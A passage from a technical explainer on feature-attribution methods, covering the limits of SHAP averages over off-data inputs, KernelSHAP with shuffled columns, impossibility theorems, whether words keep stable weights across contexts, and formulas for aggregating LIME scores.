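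The theorems use a larger set, the extended support, which contains every combination of values that the features take individually. If some people in the data are two years old and others are retired, the extended support includes a retired two-year-old. Drawing each feature's value independently of the others gives the extended distribution.

### A feature that scores zero on all the data

Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a counterexample in which the data lie on a ring in the plane. The function varies with both features along the ring, yet the SHAP value of the first feature, $x_1$, is zero at every point on it. This is possible because many of the mixed inputs that interventional SHAP evaluates fall in the hole or outside the ring. There are no data there, so the function's values can be chosen to offset the effect of $x_1$ on the ring.

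They found the function with a linear program. They divided the plane into grid cells and treated the function's value in each cell as an unknown. SHAP values are linear in these unknowns, so they could constrain the SHAP values to be zero in the cells that contain data while maximising the difference in the function's value between two cells with the same $x_2$ and different $x_1$. One of their smaller examples has nine cells, four of which contain data.

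An example of that size can be worked by hand. Let the inputs (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1) be equally likely. The table gives the output for every combination of values, with the four real inputs in bold.

| | $x_2=-1$ | $x_2=0$ | $x_2=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1=1$ | −3 | **1** | −3 |
| $x_1=0$ | **0** | 0 | **0** |
| $x_1=-1$ | 3 | **−1** | 3 |

On the data, the output equals $x_1$, so $x_2$ is discardable. The feature $x_1$ is not discardable, because the inputs (1, 0) and (−1, 0) agree on $x_2$ but have different outputs.

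Each feature is 0 half the time, 1 a quarter of the time and −1 a quarter of the time. The base value $v(\varnothing)$ is the average of 1, −1, 0 and 0, which is 0. At the input (1, 0),

$$\begin{aligned}
v(\{1\})&=\tfrac12 f(1,0)+\tfrac14 f(1,1)+\tfrac14 f(1,-1)=\tfrac12-\tfrac34-\tfrac34=-1,\\
v(\{2\})&=\tfrac12 f(0,0)+\tfrac14 f(1,0)+\tfrac14 f(-1,0)=0+\tfrac14-\tfrac14=0,\\
v(\{1,2\})&=f(1,0)=1.
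\end{aligned}$$

The Shapley formula for two features then gives

$$\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1-0)+\tfrac12(1-0)=0,\qquad \phi_2=\tfrac12(0-0)+\tfrac12\big(1-(-1)\big)=1.$$

At (−1, 0) every sign flips: $v(\{1\})=-\tfrac12+\tfrac34+\tfrac34=1$, $v(\{2\})=0$ and the output is −1. So $\phi_1=\tfrac12(1)+\tfrac12(-1)=0$ and $\phi_2=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac12(-1-1)=-1$.

At (0, 1), $v(\{1\})$ is an average of three zeros, so it is 0, and $v(\{2\})=\tfrac12(0)+\tfrac14(-3)+\tfrac14(3)=0$. The output is also 0, so both attributions are 0. By the same arithmetic, both are 0 at (0, −1).

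The mean absolute attribution of $x_1$ is therefore 0, and that of $x_2$ is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0)/4 = ½. The summary assigns all the importance to $x_2$, even though $x_1$ determines every output and $x_2$ is not needed to predict any output in the data.

A second model outputs $x_1$ everywhere. It agrees with the first on all four real inputs, but its averages are ½ for $x_1$ and 0 for $x_2$. The two models' rankings are opposite only because of inputs that never occur.

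Conditional SHAP gets this example right. At (1, 0), it fills in $x_2$ only from inputs with $x_1=1$, so $v(\{1\})=1$ and $x_1$ receives all the credit. But it can credit features that the model does not use, as it did with body mass index. The theorems that follow cover only interventional SHAP.

### Why the extended support is enough

Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that a feature is discardable over the extended support if and only if its SHAP value is zero at every point of that support. In the example, the hidden dependence on feature 1 appears at (1, 1), where $v(\{1\})=-1$, $v(\{2\})=0$ and the output is −3, so $\phi_1=\tfrac12(-1)+\tfrac12(-3)=-2$.

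With two features the proof takes a few lines. Setting $\phi_1=0$ in the Shapley formula and rearranging gives

$$f(x_1,x_2)=v(\varnothing)+v(\{2\})-v(\{1\}).$$

Here $v(\{2\})$ depends only on $x_2$, and $v(\{1\})$ depends only on $x_1$. If we hold $x_1$ fixed and average both sides over the values of $x_2$, the left side becomes $v(\{1\})$ by definition, and the right side becomes a constant minus $v(\{1\})$. So $2v(\{1\})$ is a constant, and $f$ depends only on $x_2$. The averaging step needs the equation to hold for every $x_2$ paired with this $x_1$, including pairs that never occur in the data. In the four-input example, the equation holds at (1, 0) but not at (1, 1) or (1, −1), so the averaging step fails.

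The general proof works the same way. Write the attribution as $\phi_i=A_if-B_if$, where $A_i f$ is the weighted average of the terms $v(S\cup\{i\})$ and $B_i f$ is the weighted average of the terms $v(S)$. Every term in $B_i f$ averages over feature $i$, so $B_if$ never depends on it. If $\phi_i$ is zero everywhere, $A_i f$ equals $B_i f$ and doesn't depend on feature $i$ either. One term of $A_i f$ is $f$ itself, with weight $1/d$, and the others are averages of $f$ with positive weights. This makes $A_i$ invertible. Since $A_i$ maps functions that don't depend on feature $i$ to functions that don't depend on it, so does its inverse. Applying the inverse to $A_i f$ gives $f$, so $f$ doesn't depend on feature $i$.

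The hard part is proving invertibility. When features are correlated, the order of averaging over them can matter, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues needed tools from Lie theory, the study of transformations that do not commute, to show that the terms cannot cancel.

Features that are each discardable on the extended support can also be safely dropped together, because changing them one at a time never produces an input outside that support. On the original data, this is not safe when features are duplicated.

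### Small instead of zero

Real averages are rarely exactly zero, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues also prove an approximate version. Suppose the output lies between 0 and 1, and compute and average the SHAP values over the extended distribution. If the mean absolute attribution of feature $i$ is at most $\varepsilon$, some function $g$ that does not use feature $i$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}^*\big[(f-g)^2\big]\le d^2\varepsilon ,$$

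where $\mathbb{E}^*$ is the average over the extended distribution and $d$ is the number of features.

This bound is weak unless $\varepsilon$ is tiny. Always predicting ½ gives a squared error of at most ¼, so the bound is informative only when $d^2\varepsilon$ is below ¼. That requires $\varepsilon$ to be under 0.0025 with 10 features, and under about 0.00004 with 79, the number in the mortality model of Lundberg and colleagues. Ranking last is not evidence that a feature meets such a threshold.

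An intermediate step in the proof gives a more useful bound, that the squared error is at most $d^2$ times the mean *squared* attribution. With $d = 10$ features and a root mean square attribution of 0.005, some function without the feature is within a root mean square error of 0.05. The bound based on the mean absolute attribution could not guarantee anything in this case if the attributions were all about that size, which is another reason to report the root mean square.

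The factor $d$ arises because SHAP splits each interaction equally among the features involved. An interaction among all $d$ features therefore adds only $1/d$ of its size to each feature's attribution, so the attribution can understate the feature's role by a factor of $d$.

### Shuffling the columns

Computing exact SHAP values requires $v(S)$ for every set of features, and 30 features have over a billion sets. Most analysts use KernelSHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee. It samples some sets, fits a linear regression that predicts the model's output from which features are present, and reports the coefficients as attributions. Nobody has established how close these coefficients come to the exact SHAP values, so a theorem about SHAP might not have applied to the numbers analysts see.

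Bhattacharjee and colleagues avoid this problem by proving the result for KernelSHAP directly. In the large-sample limit, its coefficients are also weighted sums of the terms $v(S)$. The weights are never negative for sets that contain feature $i$, and the weight of the full set is again $1/d$. The proof needs only these properties, so KernelSHAP's averages are a sound basis for discarding features even if they are poor estimates of SHAP. The bound becomes $d^2(\varepsilon+\eta)$, where $\eta$ is the gap between the sample average and its large-sample limit.

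To apply the theorem, an analyst changes only the data:

1. Shuffle each column of the data table independently, so that every row mixes values from different inputs.
2. Run KernelSHAP with the shuffled table as both the inputs to explain and the reference data.
3. Average the absolute attributions as usual.

In the four-input example, there are 16 equally likely ways to combine an $x_1$ from one row with an $x_2$ from another.

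| Shuffled inputs | Share of combinations | $\phi_1$ | $\phi_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 8/16 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 0) | 2/16 | 0 | 1 |
| (−1, 0) | 2/16 | 0 | −1 |
| (1, 1), (1, −1) | 2/16 | −2 | −1 |
| (−1, 1), (−1, −1) | 2/16 | 2 | 1 |

The mean absolute attribution of $x_1$ rises from 0 to 4/16 × 2 = ½. That of $x_2$ is 8/16 × 1 = ½, as before. The two averages are now equal, so a reader would have no reason to discard $x_1$ based on them.

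### What the repair costs

$x_2$ still receives credit after shuffling. Its score is correct for the extended support, where changing $x_2$ from 0 to 1 can move the output from 1 to −3, but $x_2$ can still be discarded on the real data. The guarantee is that a feature can be dropped if its score after shuffling is small enough; a large score doesn't show that the feature is needed on the real data. Bhattacharjee and colleagues do not recommend their procedure as a first choice for selecting features, and say that better methods exist.

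The repair also relies on the off-data inputs that caused the problem. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, object to this kind of shuffling because it can produce records of people who finished school before they were born, and the model has to extrapolate to score them. One of their alternatives predicts each feature from the others, after a transformation that keeps values in range, and shuffles only the prediction errors. For two features with a correlation of 0.95, the new points stay within the region of the real data, whereas ordinary shuffling scatters them far outside it.

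The two groups disagree less than they seem to, because they want to avoid different mistakes. Shuffling whole columns protects against dropping a feature that the model uses, but it also keeps some features that never matter in practice. The restricted version measures only the information that a feature adds to the others. It suits an analyst who wants to know which features are needed for real inputs, but two identical columns would both score zero, and dropping both would be a mistake.

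The approximate theorem bounds the average error over shuffled inputs, but real inputs may be a small fraction of these. If they make up 1%, an average squared error of 0.001 over the shuffled data is compatible with 0.1 on the real data. The average can also hide large errors on a few inputs. An analyst can check for both problems by comparing the model's output on each real input with its average output over the feature's values.

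Other researchers change the attributions instead. *Shapley explainability on the data manifold* (2020) reports experimental evidence against evaluating the model off the data manifold and offers two ways to estimate conditional Shapley values. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) reply in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that conditional values depend too heavily on the data distribution. They propose keeping the interventional approach but evaluating the model only in the region where data occur. The resulting attributions are robust to changes in the model outside that region, but an analyst must first decide where the region ends.

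### Are such functions contrived?

One objection is that nobody trains a model like the one in the table. Its outputs reverse sign and triple in size as soon as an input leaves the data, and finding the ring function required a linear program.

The objection is right about the exact zero. Replace the −3 and 3 in the corners of the table with $-c$ and $c$. The attributions at (1, 0) become

$$\phi_1=\frac{3-c}{4},\qquad \phi_2=\frac{1+c}{4},$$

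so $x_1$ scores zero only at $c=3$, and any small change to the corners breaks the cancellation. But the distortion doesn't need fine-tuning. The attributions match the model's behaviour on the data only at $c=-1$, where the output is $x_1$ everywhere. If the model returns a neutral 0 for unfamiliar combinations, which is hardly strange, $x_2$ already gets a quarter of the credit. It overtakes $x_1$ once $c$ exceeds 1.

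Ordinary training does little to keep $c$ near −1, since the training data contain no corners. *Threading the Needle of On and Off-Manifold Value Functions for Shapley Explanations* (2022) describes an image classifier that tends to predict "dog" when many random pixels are black. SHAP blacks out pixels to simulate missing features, so this quirk would affect its explanation of every dog photograph. Someone may also exploit this freedom on purpose, in which case the model can't be dismissed as contrived. The same paper describes how Slack and colleagues manipulated SHAP explanations by training models that differed from the originals only off the data.

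In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) give a more general reply. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some pattern of predictions on a random sample of inputs that the explained prediction alone does not rule out. Interventional SHAP values are never informative for decision trees of unlimited depth, even when the data cover the whole space. For any SHAP values at one input and any predictions on the sample, some deep tree produces both. The same is true of sums of deep one-feature trees, even though SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly for this class. SHAP becomes informative when the trees have a fixed maximum depth.

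The deep trees in this proof are also contrived, since they match the sample by means of tiny, isolated regions that ordinary training might never create. Even so, anyone who trusts a zero score is assuming that the model is reasonably simple, including away from the data, and Günther and colleagues ask that this assumption be stated and supported. A shallow tree's depth limit gives it some support, but a low average SHAP value alone gives it none for a large neural network. Existence proofs cannot establish how often ordinary training produces a seriously misleading score, which is an empirical question.

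### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Single attributions can mislead even when every combination of values is realistic. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) constructs two-feature classifiers in which, for one prediction, the feature that matters scores zero and the other feature does not. For example, let both features be 0 or 1, with all four combinations equally likely, and let the output be 0 whenever $x_1=1$, 1 at (0, 1) and −3 at (0, 0). At (1, 1), $x_1=1$ alone determines the output, yet $\phi_1=0$ and $\phi_2=\tfrac12$. *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds* (2024) proves that an irrelevant feature can have the largest score. Averaging absolute attributions helps here. The data cover the extended support, so the theorem implies that $x_1$ scores above zero somewhere, and its mean absolute attribution is ½.

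*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) contains the best-known negative results. They apply to methods that are complete and linear, such as SHAP and Integrated Gradients. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, and linear if its attributions for the sum of two models are the sums of its attributions for each model. The theorems are about using an input's attributions to infer how the model behaves near that input, such as whether raising a feature would raise the output. If the class of possible models is moderately rich, as it is for neural networks, no rule for making these inferences from the attributions is guaranteed to beat random guessing.

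For example, the one-feature models $f(x)=x$ and $g(x)=1-x$ both output 0.5 at $x=0.5$. If $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, 0.5 is also each model's average output, so both attributions are 0. But $f$ rises with $x$ and $g$ falls, so any rule that infers the direction using only the prediction and the attribution must give the same answer for both and be wrong about one. A rich class of models also contains such pairs for other inputs and attributions.

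This means we can't build a global summary by inferring a local effect from each attribution and counting the results. Even if 80% of patients have a positive attribution for blood pressure, lowering blood pressure might not lower the predicted risk for any of them.

The theorems don't rule out learning from many attributions together. If an analyst plots the attributions of $f$ and $g$ against $x$, one line rises and the other falls, so the plot distinguishes the two models even though a single attribution could not. The mean absolute attribution is ¼ for both, so it cannot distinguish them. The theorems also don't show that attributions are wrong for a particular trained model, since they describe the worst case over a class. They are consistent with the theorem on the extended support, a positive result about a complete and linear method, because that theorem uses the attributions at every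 point, while Bilodeau and colleagues allow only one.

Günther and colleagues extend their result from one explanation to any finite number, and mention that this affects the practice of averaging SHAP values. If trees can be arbitrarily deep, even a million exact SHAP values can't rule out any pattern of predictions on new inputs with certainty. This too is compatible with the KernelSHAP theorem, because a tree that behaves differently between the sampled points would have a large $\eta$, and the analyst can't determine $\eta$ from the sample. If the model was fixed before the sample was drawn, a large sample makes a large $\eta$ unlikely. The conclusion is then probable but not certain, and Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic guarantees to future work.

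Correlated features limit what summaries can show, even when the functions are simple. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that one group of correlated features is enough to make attributions that score each feature separately fail, and proposes scoring groups instead. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove that the ranking of two collinear features is effectively a coin flip. An analyst therefore can't conclude anything from which of two nearly identical features ranks higher, even if both have large averages.

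Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding what one wants to know about the model and then running it repeatedly to find out, which can work better than elaborate attribution methods. In the four-input example, two runs are enough to show that the model uses $x_1$, because the outputs at (1, 0) and (−1, 0) differ.

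## Does a word have one weight across contexts?

A list of a classifier's most important words gives each word one weight, but attribution methods score each occurrence of a word in a text separately. To make the list, an analyst groups occurrences by spelling and averages their scores, so "good" in "a good film" and "good" in "not good at all" share an entry. The entry is faithful only if the word's score hardly changes from one context to another, and for many words it changes a lot.

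Researchers still publish such lists. *Explainable Collaborative Problem Solving Diagnosis with BERT using SHAP* (2025) explains a language model that classifies what people say while they solve problems together. For each class, the paper averages each word's SHAP values over all utterances and reports the 20 words whose averages are furthest from zero.

### A weight that occurs in no review

Suppose 100 film reviews contain "good". A sentiment classifier gives it +0.4 in 80 of them and −0.6 in the other 20, where "not" precedes it. The signed mean and the mean absolute attribution are

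$$\frac{80(0.4)+20(-0.6)}{100}=0.20,\qquad \frac{80(0.4)+20(0.6)}{100}=0.44 .$$

Neither the signed mean nor the mean absolute attribution equals the word's actual score in any review. The signed mean is half the actual score in 80 reviews and has the wrong sign in the other 20. The mean absolute attribution is about the right size for the 80 but doesn't show direction.

The signed mean also depends on which reviews the analyst collected. If "not" precedes "good" in a share $p$ of them, the mean is $0.4(1-p)-0.6p=0.4-p$. It is zero when $p$ is 40% and negative above that, although the model is the same.

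A word's weight also depends on the attribution method, because "not" and "good" interact. Suppose the output is 0 without either word, 0.4 with "good" alone, −0.1 with "not" alone and −0.7 with both. Occlusion, which deletes a word and records the change in output, gives "good" a score of −0.7 − (−0.1) = −0.6 in "not good", as in the example. The Shapley rule averages this with the +0.4 that "good" adds on its own, which gives −0.1. The interaction is −1.0, the difference between the words' joint effect of −0.7 and the +0.3 sum of their separate effects. Occlusion assigns the whole interaction to each word, whereas the Shapley rule splits it between them. For the same model and reviews, the list would give "good" a weight of 0.20 under occlusion and 0.30 under the Shapley rule.

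Jin, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Hierarchical Importance Attribution*, define the context-independent importance of a word $w$ as its average occlusion score over the texts that contain it:

$$\phi^g(w)=\mathbb{E}\big[s(x)-s(x\setminus w)\mid w\in x\big],$$

where $s(x)$ is the output for text $x$ and $x\setminus w$ is the text without the word. For "good" this is 0.20 again. Jin and colleagues don't use it to describe what a word does in a particular sentence. They use it as a baseline, so that the extra effect of a phrase such as "not interesting" appears as the difference between the phrase's score and the sum of its words' scores.

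A dictionary can also store more than an average weight for each word. *Sentiment Analysis in Finance* (2023) builds one from the SHAP values of a model that reads financial headlines. It stores the count, mean, minimum and maximum of each word's positive and negative contributions separately. "Good" would have 80 positive occurrences averaging 0.4 and 20 negative ones averaging 0.6 in size. A reader could see that one occurrence in five is negative but not why, because the method discards adverbs and other function words, a group that normally includes "not".

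### Testing a general statement with ExSum

*EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) offers a way to check statements about many occurrences at once by writing each statement as a rule. An applicability function $a(u)$ determines whether the rule covers the occurrence $u$, for instance by testing whether $u$ is a positive adjective. A behaviour function $b(u)$ gives the range in which the attribution of $u$ should lie. This range may be constant or depend on other words' scores, for example "higher than the score of every verb in the sentence".

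Three numbers describe a rule's quality. Let $U$ be a random occurrence, drawn by picking a text and then a word in it, and let $e(U)$ be its attribution. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{coverage}&=\Pr[a(U)=1],\\
\text{validity}&=\Pr[e(U)\in b(U)\mid a(U)=1],\\
\text{sharpness}&=\mathbb{E}\big[1-P_E(b(U))\mid a(U)=1\big],
\end{aligned}$$

where $P_E(b)$ is the share of all attributions in the data that fall in the range $b$. (The full definition leaves out the occurrence's own value, so that a very common score such as exactly zero doesn't count against a rule.) A range from −1 to 1 is always valid but has zero sharpness, since every score falls in it.

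In the film-review example, the signed mean suggests the rule "'good' scores between 0.1 and 0.3", which has a validity of zero. Widening the range to −0.6 to 0.4 makes the rule always valid but nearly useless. Changing the applicability function works better. The rule "'good' without 'not' before it scores between 0.35 and 0.45" is always valid and much sharper, and it loses only a fifth of the coverage. A second rule for "good" after "not" restores the rest. ExSum can combine such rules by giving one precedence or by intersecting their ranges.

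Zhou and colleagues begin with a review that calls a script "memorable" despite a shaky plot. A version of the language model RoBERTa correctly labels the review positive. SHAP gives "memorable" +0.48, the highest score in the sentence, and "for" −0.02. A reader might well conclude that very positive words push the model toward a positive label and that stop words (function words such as "the" and "for") have no effect.

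The first half of that conclusion becomes the rule that any word rated at least as positive as "memorable" in the dataset's sentiment ratings scores 0.48 or more. The rule covers 1.6% of words and holds for only 3.1% of those. It holds for 90.4% of them only if the range is widened to −0.01 to 1, which contains about 71% of all words' scores anyway. The second half holds more often but is still unreliable, because stop words score within 0.05 of zero only 64% of the time.

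### Rules from 1, 10 and 30 explanations

To test whether reading more explanations helps, Zhou and colleagues simulated analysts who read 1, 10 or 30. The model was 95.6% accurate on film-review sentences. They used 300 sentences to build rules and 1,910 to test them, and divided all SHAP values by one constant so that the largest absolute value was 1.

Some simulated analysts started with a belief, for example that stop words score within 0.05 of zero, and adjusted it towards the examples. Others took the middle 90% of the scores they saw. A third kind gave each word its own range, from 0.03 below its lowest observed score to 0.03 above its highest. The table shows validity on the test sentences, averaged over five random draws of examples.

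| Rule | 1 explanation | 10 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive words, adjusted belief | 63% | 71% | 66% |
| Stop words, adjusted belief | 58% | 56% | 57% |
| Positive words, observed range | 45% | 75% | 82% |
| Stop words, observed range | 73% | 84% | 86% |
| Separate range for each word seen | 41% | 68% | 78% |

A single explanation is almost useless as a basis for a rule. For positive words with an observed range, the standard deviation of validity between draws was 32 percentage points. The analysts who started from beliefs barely improved with more examples because those beliefs were wrong. Those who followed the data improved, but partly because their ranges widened. At 30 explanations, the range for positive words contained about 74% of all scores, so a validity of 82% is only 8 points above chance.

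The separate ranges are the closest thing here to a word list, though a lenient one, because each word gets a range instead of a single number. With 30 explanations, the ranges were right 78% of the time, against about 61% by chance. However, they covered only half the words in new sentences, and there were more than 500 ranges, with very different ones for similar words.

Using all 300 sentences and some automatic tuning, Zhou and colleagues wrote nine rules that cover every word. They aimed for 90% validity and got 89.4% on the test sentences. Since they chose that target, the interesting result is how wide the ranges had to be to come close to it. Six of the rules are below.

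| Rule | Share of words | Predicted range | Sharpness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly negative adjectives | 3.2% | −1 to −0.06 | 83.5% |
| Negation words | 1.2% | −1 to 0.002 | 65.1% |
| Strongly positive words | 5.1% | 0.01 to 1 | 40.0% |
| Stop words | 47.5% | about −0.07 to 0.12 | 23.5% |
| Words without sentiment | 17.1% | −0.15 to 0.15 | 15.6% |
| Weakly positive words | 15.4% | −0.11 to 1 | 11.3% |

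Overall sharpness was 26.2%, so a random score would satisfy the rules about 74% of the time. Little more than the sign is predictable for strongly positive words, and even the sign is unreliable for weakly positive ones. Negation words almost always score negative, whatever word they modify, so a word list would get the sign of "not" right but omit its effect on neighbouring words.

Scores for the stop words lean positive because masking them makes the sentence ungrammatical, and the model rates ungrammatical sentences more negatively. Part of the weight that a list would give "the" therefore comes from how the model scores inputs unlike its training data.

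### When a word's score depends on another text

The second ExSum study examined LIME attributions for a BERT model that decides whether two questions mean the same thing. Zhou and colleagues built 11 rules from 500 examples and tested them on about 40,000. Validity was 90.0% and sharpness 29.1%.

If a word occurs in both questions, the rule predicts its score from the score of its match. The two scores should differ by at most 0.07 when the model answers "different" and by at most 0.18 when it answers "same". A dictionary could not contain this rule, because the rule gives the word no value of its own. Negation words also behave differently here, scoring between −0.21 and 0.01 when the answer is "different" and between −0.10 and 0.24 when it is "same".

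In this study, Zhou and colleagues tested a word list directly. For each word in the 500 examples, they set a range around its average score, choosing the widths to match the sharpness of their rules. These ranges had a validity of 90.8% on the examples used to build them. On new questions, they covered 82.3% of the words and were right for 84.4% of those, compared with roughly 71% by chance. Knowing the word therefore helps, but less than knowing its role in the pair. The drop on new questions is also evidence that a word's score varies, because a fixed score could be learned from one occurrence, apart from the sampling noise in LIME.

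ExSum checks a rule only against the attributions, so a rule with perfect validity can still be wrong about the model. Writing the rules is also slow, taking about three hours per set.

### How far one word's score moves

Javorský, Bojar and Yvon (2023), in *Assessing Word Importance Using Models Trained for Semantic Tasks*, measured how much each word's importance score varies across contexts. They used two models, one that judges whether one sentence follows from another and one that recognises paraphrases. A separate network learned to mask as many words as possible without changing the model's answer, and a word's score reflects how likely it is to escape masking. For each word with at least 100 occurrences in the training data and 10 in the validation data, they computed the gap between its highest and lowest scores on a scale from 0 to 1. They found large gaps for most words and report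 that the largest was around 0.5 for the paraphrase model and closer to 1 for the other.

These gaps probably overstate the variation. The gap between a word's highest and lowest scores tends to grow with the number of occurrences, and one unusual sentence can make it large. Javorský and colleagues also rescaled the scores to run from 0 to 1 in every sentence. A word with a constant raw score would then get 1 in a sentence where it scores highest and less in a sentence where another word scores higher. The standard deviation of the unscaled scores would have been a better measure.

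The variation may arise in a model's later layers. Hatua (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of GPT-2*, swapped the model's internal state at a sentiment word for the state at a word of opposite sentiment, one layer at a time, and measured how much the predicted sentiment changed. The variability of this effect across contexts averaged 0.038 in the first four layers and 0.356 in the remaining eight. In the early layers, a sentiment word has almost the same effect in every context, and later layers combine it with its surroundings. This was a small experiment with constructed sentences on an old model, so the ratio may not hold for other models.

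In newer models, too, a word's effect depends on its context. Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Process Negation*, gave six open models 648 pairs of prompts such as "An animal that can fly is a" and "An animal that cannot fly is a". The models preferred the right answer for 92% to 97% of the plain prompts but only 45% to 58% of the negated ones. In at least 95% of pairs, the negation moved the models' preference in the right direction, but often not far enough to change the answer. This was partly because attention in later layers favoured the answer to the plain prompt. Blocking that attention raised Llama-3.1's accuracy on negated prompts from 50.5% to 67.8%. An analyst who only counted changed answers would therefore miss much of the context's influence.

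In the two models examined most closely, information about "not" moves to the position of the negated word, and the model then forms a representation of the whole phrase. For "not gas", this representation promotes words like "solid". The models also suppress the original concept, but more weakly. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) reports a related finding that the attention heads (components that pass information between words) supporting the original answer attend to it less under negation. Flipping the sign of a word's weight after "not" would therefore be too crude a repair, because the word partly contributes a different concept there.

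One alternative is to score combinations of features. *SPEX* (2025) estimates interactions in long inputs, and its explanations were significantly more faithful than those with one score per feature on all three of its data sets. In one text of 128 sentences, it identified the three that people had marked as relevant and scored their joint effect.

### Are some words nearly context-free?

The best counterargument is that many classifiers barely use context. Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020), in *Out of Order*, shuffled the words in sentences and found that BERT-type models kept 75% to 90% of their correct predictions on five of six classification tasks (84% for film reviews). The words' LIME scores also hardly changed on four tasks. Their average size moved by only 0.008, compared with 0.036 on a grammar task, where word order matters.

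The result is weaker evidence for fixed weights than it looks. Shuffling a sentence leaves "not" in it, so a model could lower the score of "good" whenever "not" appears anywhere in the sentence and still pass the test. Pham and colleagues also computed LIME scores only for sentences whose predicted label survived five shuffles, which excludes the cases where order mattered most. And the average size of the scores can stay the same even when the scores of individual words change a lot.

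They also report that a single word, the one with the highest LIME score, is enough to predict at least 60% of the film-review labels. When a standard sentiment dictionary listed that word as positive, the sentence was always positive, and when it listed the word as negative, the sentence was negative in 94.4% of cases. But LIME scores words using the whole sentence, so "good" might never have been the top word in "not good", and such uses would then not count against the finding.

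*Corpus-level and Concept-based Explanations for Interpretable Document Classification* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) tested fixed weights more directly. It derived one weight per word and class from a BERT model's attention and multiplied these weights together in a simple classifier. This classifier agreed with the BERT model on 84% to 86% of news articles, film reviews and product reviews. The BERT model was wrong 16% to 22% of the time when the two disagreed, compared with about 5% when they agreed. The test has a similar weakness, because the simple classifier used only the five words with the highest attention in each document, and attention depends on context.

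Their lists do contain words that plausibly have a stable role. The numbers 7, 8 and 9 rank high for positive film reviews because reviewers give marks out of ten, and "boston" ranks high for business news because many of the articles came from *The Boston Globe*. Word lists are good for finding quirks like these.

How much context matters depends on the task. *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* (2024) finds that scrambling word order hardly affects RoBERTa on film reviews and paraphrases, but quickly ruins its performance on yes/no reading questions and questions about cause and effect. In *Baszta* (2026), which presents a Polish safety classifier, a model with fixed weights for words and short character sequences scores 0.868 on validation data, compared with 0.911 for the language model. The paper concludes that the task is largely lexical. Even if the task is largely lexical,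 the language model could reach the same answers through interactions between words, and only its own attributions or outputs can show whether it does.

Even within one task, whether a word can be given one fixed weight depends on the sentence. *Financial Language Models as Applied Artificial Intelligence Systems for News-Based Trading* (2026) compares a fixed sentiment dictionary with the language model LLaMA-3 on 1,200 news articles. Where the wording is straightforward, the dictionary is right 64% of the time and LLaMA-3 81%. With negation, accuracy is 46% for the dictionary and 78% for LLaMA-3, and with contrasting clauses it is 44% and 80%. An overall accuracy figure would not show that fixed weights are much less accurate on sentences with negation or contrast.

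### How to find the words with a stable weight

An analyst can measure how stable a word's weight is from the attributions used to build the list. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (2018) plots a feature's SHAP values against the feature's own values and treats vertical spread at a single value as a sign of interactions. When the method masks missing words, every occurrence of "good" has the same value, "present", so all the variation in its scores is vertical spread. If a model added up one fixed weight per word, each occurrence would score that weight and the spread would be zero.

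In the film-review example, the variance of the score is 0.8 × 0.4² + 0.2 × 0.6² − 0.2² = 0.16. The standard deviation is 0.4, twice the mean, so a single weight describes the word poorly. The score doesn't vary among the 80 reviews without "not" or among the 20 with it, so the presence of "not" explains all the variation. In real data, the condition is harder to find. Lundberg and colleagues point out that spread alone doesn't identify its cause, and that an analyst has to compute interaction values to confirm one. In their mortality model, most of the spread for systolic blood pressure came from an interaction with age.

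The same calculation works for a whole vocabulary. Suppose "dreadful" also occurs in 100 reviews and always scores −0.5. The variance between the two words' means is 0.1225, and the average variance within a word is (0.16 + 0)/2 = 0.08. The word's identity then accounts for 0.1225/0.2025, or 60%, of the total variance, which is the most that any list with one weight per word can explain.

Some of the variation in a word's scores across texts comes from the probability scale and sampling noise rather than from how the model combines words. On the probability scale, scores shrink when the model is already confident. If "good" always adds 2 to the log odds, it raises the probability from 0.50 to 0.88 in a neutral review but only from 0.95 to 0.99 in an enthusiastic one. The analyst should therefore compute attributions in log odds before concluding that a word depends on context. SHAP and LIME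 also add sampling noise. The analyst can estimate the variance of this noise by explaining the same text several times, then subtract it from the total variance.

Rare words need separate treatment because a word that occurs once has no spread and would look perfectly stable. It helps to require a minimum number of occurrences, and to choose the stable words on one set of texts and check their ranges on another. Words that pass can keep a single weight. The others need a separate entry in the list for each context that matters, such as "good" and "good after 'not'".

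## Does the choice of averaging formula decide which words rank highest?

Even if every word had a stable weight, an analyst would still have to decide how much frequency should count. A word that contributes a little to the prediction in thousands of texts could count as important, and so could one that contributes a lot in twenty. Some common formulas rank the first word higher, and others rank the second higher.

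### Three formulas and their assumptions

A comparison by van der Linden, Haned and Kanoulas (2019), in *Global Aggregations of Local Explanations for Black Box models*, covers three ways of combining LIME scores. If $W_{ij}$ is the score of word $j$ in document $i$, they are

$$\begin{aligned}
I_j^{\text{LIME}}&=\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i |W_{ij}|},\\
I_j^{\text{avg}}&=\frac{\sum_i |W_{ij}|}{\text{number of documents with } W_{ij}\neq 0},\\
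I_j^{H}&=\Big(1-\frac{H_j-H_{\min}}{H_{\max}-H_{\min}}\Big)\,I_j^{\text{LIME}}.
\end{aligned}$$

The first formula comes from Ribeiro and colleagues, who used it to choose a few explanations for a person to read. They wanted high scores for words that help explain many documents. The square root matters for that choice, which adds up the importance of several words. It doesn't affect the ranking of words, because the larger of two totals also has the larger root. The formula therefore ranks words in the same order as their mean absolute attribution over all documents, if absent words count as zero. Using it means assuming that more frequent words affect the model more.

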